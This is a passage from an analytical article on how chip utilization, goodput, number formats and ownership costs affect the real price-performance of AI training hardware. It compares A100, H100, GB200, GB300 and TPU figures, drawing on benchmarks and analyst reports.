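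Providers can choose any method if they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. A provider that assumes 40% utilization stays within that margin only if the true utilization is between 28% and 52%. This is a reasonable requirement for developers, who can measure tokens per second, but few outsiders could meet it.

The annex calls U "GPU utilisation", which is also the name of a misleading percentage in monitoring tools. A provider that entered that percentage, which is often close to 100%, could overstate its compute several times over. MFU fits the Commission's rules better, since they don't require providers to count activation recomputation.

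Providers must also count every operation equally, whatever its number format. The formula must therefore use the same peak that the utilization figure is based on. Multiplying the FP8 peak by a utilization percentage based on the BF16 peak would usually double the estimate.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how well the company's models predict text after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, far less than outsiders had assumed, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low compute to rapid algorithmic progress.

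Algorithmic progress explains how a strong model could need so few FLOPs, but not which input made a particular outside estimate too high. Low utilization is only one possible reason.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, revised his estimate of the compute used for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs in FP8, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He now thinks a quarter as many FLOPs is likely, with 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion and 60 training tokens per active parameter instead of 120. The implied number of H100s falls only by half, to 25,000, because he also assumes that Anthropic trained in BF16, which has half the peak throughput of FP8 on these chips.

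Nesov also lowered his assumed utilization from 60–70% to about 40%, but this figure concerns the cost of serving the model to users. His estimate of training compute fell fourfold because he changed his figures for the model's size and the amount of training data. He had no new evidence about training utilization.

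## What utilization does to price-performance

Analysts usually track hardware progress in peak throughput per dollar, but developers pay for chip time and get useful arithmetic for only part of it. Between the A100 and the H100, a drop in utilization could shrink the gain in price-performance from 58% to 8%. Utilization has held up better in the move to Blackwell racks, where the gain depends more on the number format and on which costs the analyst includes.

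### Delivered FLOPs per dollar

Delivered price-performance is the useful training computation that a dollar buys:

Delivered FLOPs per dollar = peak throughput × MFU × goodput ÷ cost per unit of chip time

Goodput is the share of paid chip time that produces lasting progress. The cost of chip time can be a rental price or the total cost of ownership, which spreads the price of the chips, servers and network over their working life and adds running costs such as power.

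For example, an H100 that costs $1.42 an hour could perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in that hour at its BF16 peak, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. With 40% MFU and 90% goodput, a dollar buys 9.0 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOPs, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOPs costs about $11 million, compared with $4 million at peak.

Because the terms multiply, their growth factors do too:

Growth in delivered price-performance = growth in peak price-performance × growth in MFU × growth in goodput

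Low utilization alone doesn't change how fast price-performance grows. If every chip generation ran at 20% of peak, delivered and peak price-performance would grow at the same rate. The rates differ only when MFU × goodput changes.

### From the A100 to the H100

Fernandez and colleagues ran the same training workload on both chips, which provides numbers for the formula. The table assumes that an H100 hour costs twice as much as an A100 hour and that goodput is the same on both.

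| | A100 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput (TFLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 3.17 |
| MFU | 59.67% | 40.77% | 0.68 |
| Delivered throughput (TFLOP/s) | 186 | 403 | 2.17 |
| Relative cost per hour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak throughput per unit of cost | 312 | 495 | 1.58 |
| Delivered throughput per unit of cost | 186 | 202 | 1.08 |

Peak price-performance improves by 58% and delivered price-performance by 8%. Spread over two years, those gains are 26% and 4% a year. Over the same period, peak throughput grows by a factor of 1.78 a year and delivered throughput by a factor of 1.47.

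The result is very sensitive to the price ratio. If an H100 costs more than 2.17 times as much as an A100, it delivers less training per dollar. Epoch AI's data on chip sales imply a ratio of about 2.5 in early 2023, when the H100 offered only 27% more peak performance per dollar. With the measured drop in MFU, it would have delivered 13% less training per dollar than the A100. The ratio of full costs may be closer to 2, since an H100 doesn't need 2.5 times as much building space or staff time.

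Patel and Nishball (2024), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, saw the same problem at the time. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, they called the H100's gain over the A100 in performance per dollar of ownership cost "poor". They blamed the price increase, which they attributed mostly to Nvidia's high margins.

### When peak figures understate progress

In Epoch AI's small sample of large training runs, peak throughput per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year and utilization by a factor of 1.1, which together imply that delivered throughput per chip grew by a factor of 1.55 a year. If utilization rose at that rate for six years, a series based on peak throughput would understate the growth in price-performance by a factor of nearly 1.8, regardless of how prices changed.

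The next table applies different utilization trends to Epoch AI's current estimate that peak price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023. The first row uses the drop in utilization from the A100 to the H100, spread over two years.

| Yearly change in utilization | Yearly growth in delivered price-performance | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −17% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| None | 49% | 1.7 years |
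| +10% | 64% | 1.4 years |

A trend of −17% a year could not last long, because utilization would halve about every four years. The +10% trend is also doubtful for recent years, because the rise flattens once mixture-of-experts models enter the sample. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the price-performance trend runs from 36% to 66% a year, so a 10% annual rise in utilization would raise the estimate to about the upper end of that interval.

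### What training on H100s costs

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, August 2025) puts dollar figures on utilization, using training benchmarks from an H100 cluster that Nvidia runs internally. The study assumes a cost of $1.42 per GPU-hour, which excludes any profit for a cloud provider.

One test trained GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. The hardware was the same each time.

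| Software version | MFU in BF16 | MFU in FP8 | Cost per million tokens in FP8 | Cost of 300 billion tokens in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34% | 29.5% | $0.72 | $218,000 |
| December 2024 | 54% | 39.5% | $0.54 | $162,000 |

Training became 57% faster in BF16 and 34% faster in FP8 within a year. Patel and Nishball credit better fused kernels and a communication library that occupies fewer of the GPU's multiprocessors, among other changes. A price-performance series based on peak throughput would show no progress over this period apart from changes in price.

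The December 2024 software processed nearly 1.5 times as many tokens per second in FP8 as in BF16, even though its utilization, measured against the FP8 peak, was lower in FP8.

Software gains eventually slow down. Training speed on Llama 3 8B improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. By then, Nvidia had been shipping H100-generation chips in volume for nearly two years.

Patel and Nishball also increased the number of GPUs while keeping the batch for each copy of the model constant.

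| Model | H100s | MFU in BF16 | MFU in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 53.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 405B | 576 to 2,304 | about 54% | about 43% |

Cluster size barely affected cost per token in BF16. In FP8, the 70B model lost about 7% of its speed between 64 and 2,048 GPUs. Faster arithmetic leaves less time to overlap communication with computation, which may explain why cluster size mattered more in FP8.

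In a benchmark on 2,304 GPUs, training Llama 3 405B in BF16 cost $1.95 per million tokens, or $29.1 million for 15 trillion tokens. Meta's own run on 16,384 GPUs reached an MFU of 41%. At that utilization and the same hourly cost, training would cost $2.57 per million tokens, or $38.5 million in total. If goodput were also 90%, the total would be about $43 million, nearly 50% more than the benchmark figure. These figures exclude failed runs, experiments and salaries.

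Utilization also affects what a cloud provider's chips are worth. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that one of Google Cloud's older H100 systems reached about 10% lower MFU than average on models like Llama 70B, and 15–20% lower on a mixture-of-experts model. Patel and Nishball conclude that customers should pay 10–20% less for that system. All these systems have the same peak throughput, so comparing them by peak throughput would miss the difference.

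### What GB200 racks add

For a large cloud company, Patel and Nishball estimate the following purchase costs.

| | H100 server (8 GPUs) | GB200 rack (72 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Server or rack alone | $190,000 | $3.1 million |
| Including network, storage and other items | $250,000 | $3.9 million |
| Total per GPU | $31,000 | $54,000 |

The GB200 costs about 1.7 times as much per GPU to buy as the H100. Operating costs rise less, even though the chip draws 1,200 W instead of 700 W, so the total cost of ownership is about 1.6 times as high. A GB200 therefore has to train at least 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to be worth its cost. Its BF16 peak is 2.5 times as high, so its MFU can be up to 37% lower than the H100's before the advantage disappears.

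Poor reliability could use up some of that margin. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper backplane that connects the 72 GPUs over NVLink still failed too often, even after extensive testing before use, and the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor. Time lost to these failures lowers goodput. Nvidia's engineers measured a GB200 at 2.3 times the speed of an H100 on Qwen3-235B. At that speed, the two chips would cost the same per useful FLOP if the GB200's goodput fell to about 70% of the H100's. If the H100s had 90% goodput, the GB200s would break even at about 62%.

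The statement about large runs is now out of date. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes 2026 benchmark runs, one on 8,192 GB200s and one on 8,192 GB300s. They took 7 minutes and 2 minutes, so they are weak evidence about reliability. Reflection's 22-day Beam run on GB300 racks is more informative. It finished and achieved 77% goodput, but there was no matching H100 run to compare it with.

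The hourly costs of the GB200 and GB300 relative to the H100 have hardly changed. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* lists ownership costs for July 2026 of $1.17 an hour for an H100, $1.86 for a GB200 and $2.31 for a GB300. The table shows several measured speedups over the H100, each divided by the ratio of the newer chip's hourly cost to the H100's.

| New chip | Basis of comparison with the H100 | Gain in throughput | Gain per dollar |
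|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | BF16 peak | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| GB200 | Qwen3-235B, BF16 on both | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 on both | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4 against FP8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| GB300 | BF16 peak | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| GB300 | Llama 3 70B, FP8 on both | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4 against FP8 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

The Llama 3.1 405B speedups are from MLPerf. NVIDIA reported the speedup of 2.2 on 512 GPUs in one round, and those of 3.2 and 4.2 after the next. Using public rental prices instead of ownership costs, NVIDIA also calculates almost twice the performance per dollar for the GB200 in NVFP4. The figure in the Llama 3 70B row is the 2,030 TFLOP/s that NVIDIA measured on 64 GB300s divided by Patel and Nishball's result for 64 H100s. It is approximate because the two sources may count attention FLOPs differently.

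When the H100 and the GB200 use the same format, the gain per dollar is close to what the BF16 peaks suggest. Utilization did not drop between them as it did between the A100 and the H100. If a developer can switch to 4-bit training, the BF16 peaks understate the gain. However, the GB200's NVFP4 peak is five times the H100's FP8 peak, which would imply a 3.2-fold gain per dollar, and the measured gain is only 2.0-fold. All the measurements on the newer chips are Nvidia's own, and none includes goodput.

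### Formats that training can't fully use yet

Peak figures include a new number format as soon as the chip comes out, but developers take years to adopt it for training. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, both 16-bit formats reached about half of new models by their third year and became the default within five years. Epoch AI expects FP8 to become standard around 2028 if it follows the same pattern, possibly followed by 4-bit training.

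Even when a model trains in the new format, the gain may be small. NVIDIA's *Performance* lists August 2026 results for Nemotron 3 Super, one of the company's own models, of 831 TFLOP/s per GB300 in an 8-bit format and 864 in NVFP4. The gain was 4%, although the chip's 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak. On the GB200, the gain was 2%. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, gained up to 40% on GB200 racks between two MLPerf rounds when NVIDIA switched from FP8 to NVFP4, though other software improvements may have contributed.

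Epoch AI tries to adjust for narrow formats in its price-performance series. It multiplies each chip's peak by the number of bits in the format, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This works for the GB200, whose peak doubles each time the number of bits halves, but not for the GB300. In the series, the GB300 offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. The two chips have the same 8- and 16-bit peaks, and the GB300 costs more to own, so its lead apparently comes from a 4-bit peak that is 1.5 times as high.

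A buyer who trains in 8 bits gets little or none of this 32% lead. In NVIDIA's August 2026 results for 8-bit training, a GB300 was 6–39% faster than a GB200 across seven models. SemiAnalysis puts the GB300's ownership cost 24% higher, so its delivered price-performance ranged from 15% lower to 12% higher than the GB200's, depending on the model.

### Costs outside the chip

Many price-performance series divide by the price of the chip alone. In Epoch AI's data, the GB200 has 76% more peak performance per dollar than the H100. Dividing the same peak figures by SemiAnalysis' total cost of ownership gives an improvement of 58%.

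One reason is that faster chips need faster connections. Patel and Nishball estimate that networking, storage and other equipment outside the server cost about $7,500 per GPU for the H100 and $11,000 for the GB200. The GB200 rack's own price also covers the switches and backplane that join its 72 GPUs.

Those connections are part of why MFU held up on the GB200. An analyst who multiplies peak throughput by the MFU of a well-connected cluster and divides by the chip price counts the benefit of the network but not its cost. A developer who saves money on a slower network can lose those savings through lower utilization. When Singh and colleagues moved from A100s to H100s with no increase in network speed per GPU, they got only 1.8 times the throughput. If the H100s cost twice as much per hour, that would be about a tenth less training per dollar.

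### When the measurement took place

Software keeps improving after a chip's release, so a comparison between chip generations can favor either one. NVIDIA announced in 2026 that DeepSeek-V3 training had reached 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB300s, and compared this with 606 in "earlier" GB200 results, a gain of about threefold "in a single generation". But the August 2026 results, which all used the same software release, show 1,635 TFLOP/s on the GB300 and 1,276 on the GB200, a gain of 28%. Most of the threefold difference therefore came from newer software.

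The same announcement reports that software alone raised the GB300's speed on this model by half in six months. Training frameworks that started further behind gained more, about sixfold for TorchTitan and nearly tenfold for JAX. A developer who bought GB300s early and used JAX would at first have got a small fraction of the training per dollar that the hardware later delivered.

The comparison of the A100 with the H100 also depends on when the benchmarks were run. The 41% MFU on H100s came from experiments with 2024 versions of PyTorch and FlashAttention-2. Patel and Nishball's later benchmarks reached 54% on H100s with Nvidia's own training library, close to the 55% that ByteDance reported for MegaScale on A100-generation GPUs. If 55% and 54% are what each chip can achieve with mature software, delivered throughput rose by a factor of 3.1 and, at twice the cost, delivered price-performance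 improved by 55%, almost as much as peak price-performance. The models and clusters differ, so this is weaker evidence than a paired test, but it suggests that much of the shortfall was temporary, at least for dense models and teams that tune their software well.

A buyer should compare chips on the same date, because a new chip's future speed doesn't help a training run that starts today. For a long-term trend, it is fairer to compare chips at the same age. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) makes both comparisons, but for serving models rather than training them. Early Rubin racks offered five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack with current software, and more than five times that of a GB200 rack in its first months.

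### The case for peak-based series

Peak throughput figures are available for nearly every chip, often before anyone outside the manufacturer has the chip itself. Epoch AI's series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and weights each by quarterly spending on it. Nobody has measured training on all 24 with the same model and comparable software. A series limited to chips with good measurements would consist mostly of Nvidia's flagship products.

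Peak figures are also consistent, because they don't depend on the model, the cluster size or the engineers' skill, and developers can't bias them by withholding poor results. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit throughput for every GPU, so that new number formats can't cause jumps in the trend.

Over long periods, peak performance per dollar changes more than utilization does. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 offers about 37 times the peak performance per dollar of the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. MFU in the reports on large training runs mostly lies between 20% and 55%, so even moving from one end of that range to the other would change the result by less than a factor of three. Series based on peak performance are therefore good enough to show that hardware has become much cheaper for the performance it delivers over a decade.

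### The case against them

The change in utilization between two neighboring GPU generations can be as large as the gain in peak price-performance, as with the A100 and H100. The comparison between neighboring generations is the one that matters to buyers and to anyone forecasting the next few years.

Using a fixed number format keeps the figures consistent, but it can also mislead. Our World in Data acknowledges that training now usually uses lower precision and so runs faster than the site's 32-bit figures indicate. On an H100, lower-precision throughput is 16 times 32-bit throughput, so growth in 32-bit throughput can differ widely from growth in training speed. The series also covers only purchase prices, not electricity, cooling or infrastructure.

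Comparisons between manufacturers are even harder. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, argue that Google had less reason than Nvidia and AMD to state peaks that its chips can't sustain, because it mostly used its TPUs itself. Prices aren't comparable either. Epoch AI uses market prices for Nvidia's chips but something close to production cost for Google's and Amazon's, which it says makes the price-performance of Google's and Amazon's chips look better.

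Finally, the actual gain in price-performance varies by workload, which a ratio based on peak throughput doesn't reflect. The GB200 has 1.6 times the H100's peak throughput per dollar of ownership cost. For serving the DeepSeek R1 model, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* calculates an advantage of 7 to 20 times, depending on how fast each user receives text. Serving depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so even an accurate series for training would be a poor guide to it.

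### What to report in addition

Peak-based series remain useful if analysts publish a measured series beside them. The measured series could be each major chip's tokens per second on a few fixed models, with the number format, cluster size and software date. Using tokens per second avoids disputes over FLOP formulas and which peak to divide by. At least one model should be a mixture of experts, since developers now train many of them. Dividing tokens per second by the full cost per chip-hour gives tokens per dollar, and goodput from runs that last weeks would correct for failures.

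Where no measurement exists, an analyst can still calculate the utilization at which two chips would cost the same per useful FLOP:

Break-even MFU = MFU of the reference chip × (ratio of costs ÷ ratio of peaks)

Patel, Xie and Nishball apply this to Google's TPUv7. They assume that a GB300 reaches 30% MFU. At Google's own costs, a TPUv7 would match its price-performance at 15% MFU. Anthropic rents the chips for an estimated $1.60 an hour each, which raises the break-even point to 19%.

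The three analysts expect Anthropic to reach 40% utilization on TPUs, which would make its cost per useful FLOP 52% lower than on GB300s. If TPUs also reached only 30%, the saving would be 37%, so most of the advantage comes from price rather than the forecast difference in utilization.

### Useful work per FLOP

Delivered price-performance measures how many useful FLOPs a dollar buys, not how much a model learns from each FLOP. Confusing the two can make a good decision look bad. Patel and Nishball contrast the $29.1 million for Llama 3 405B with about $5 million for a DeepSeek training run. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar MFU to Meta's run, so it did not save money by using its chips much better. It needs far fewer FLOPs because it activates 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion.

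Hu's fastest 4-bit recipe finished with a higher training loss than BF16, so part of its gain per dollar would disappear if the model needed more tokens to reach the same quality.

Improvements outside the hardware may add much more to price-performance than utilization can. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This is the price of running models, not training them, and it also reflects changes in profit margins. Still, on a logarithmic scale, a 49% yearly gain in peak price-performance would account for only about a sixth to a quarter of that decline, and a 10% change in utilization for less than a tenth.
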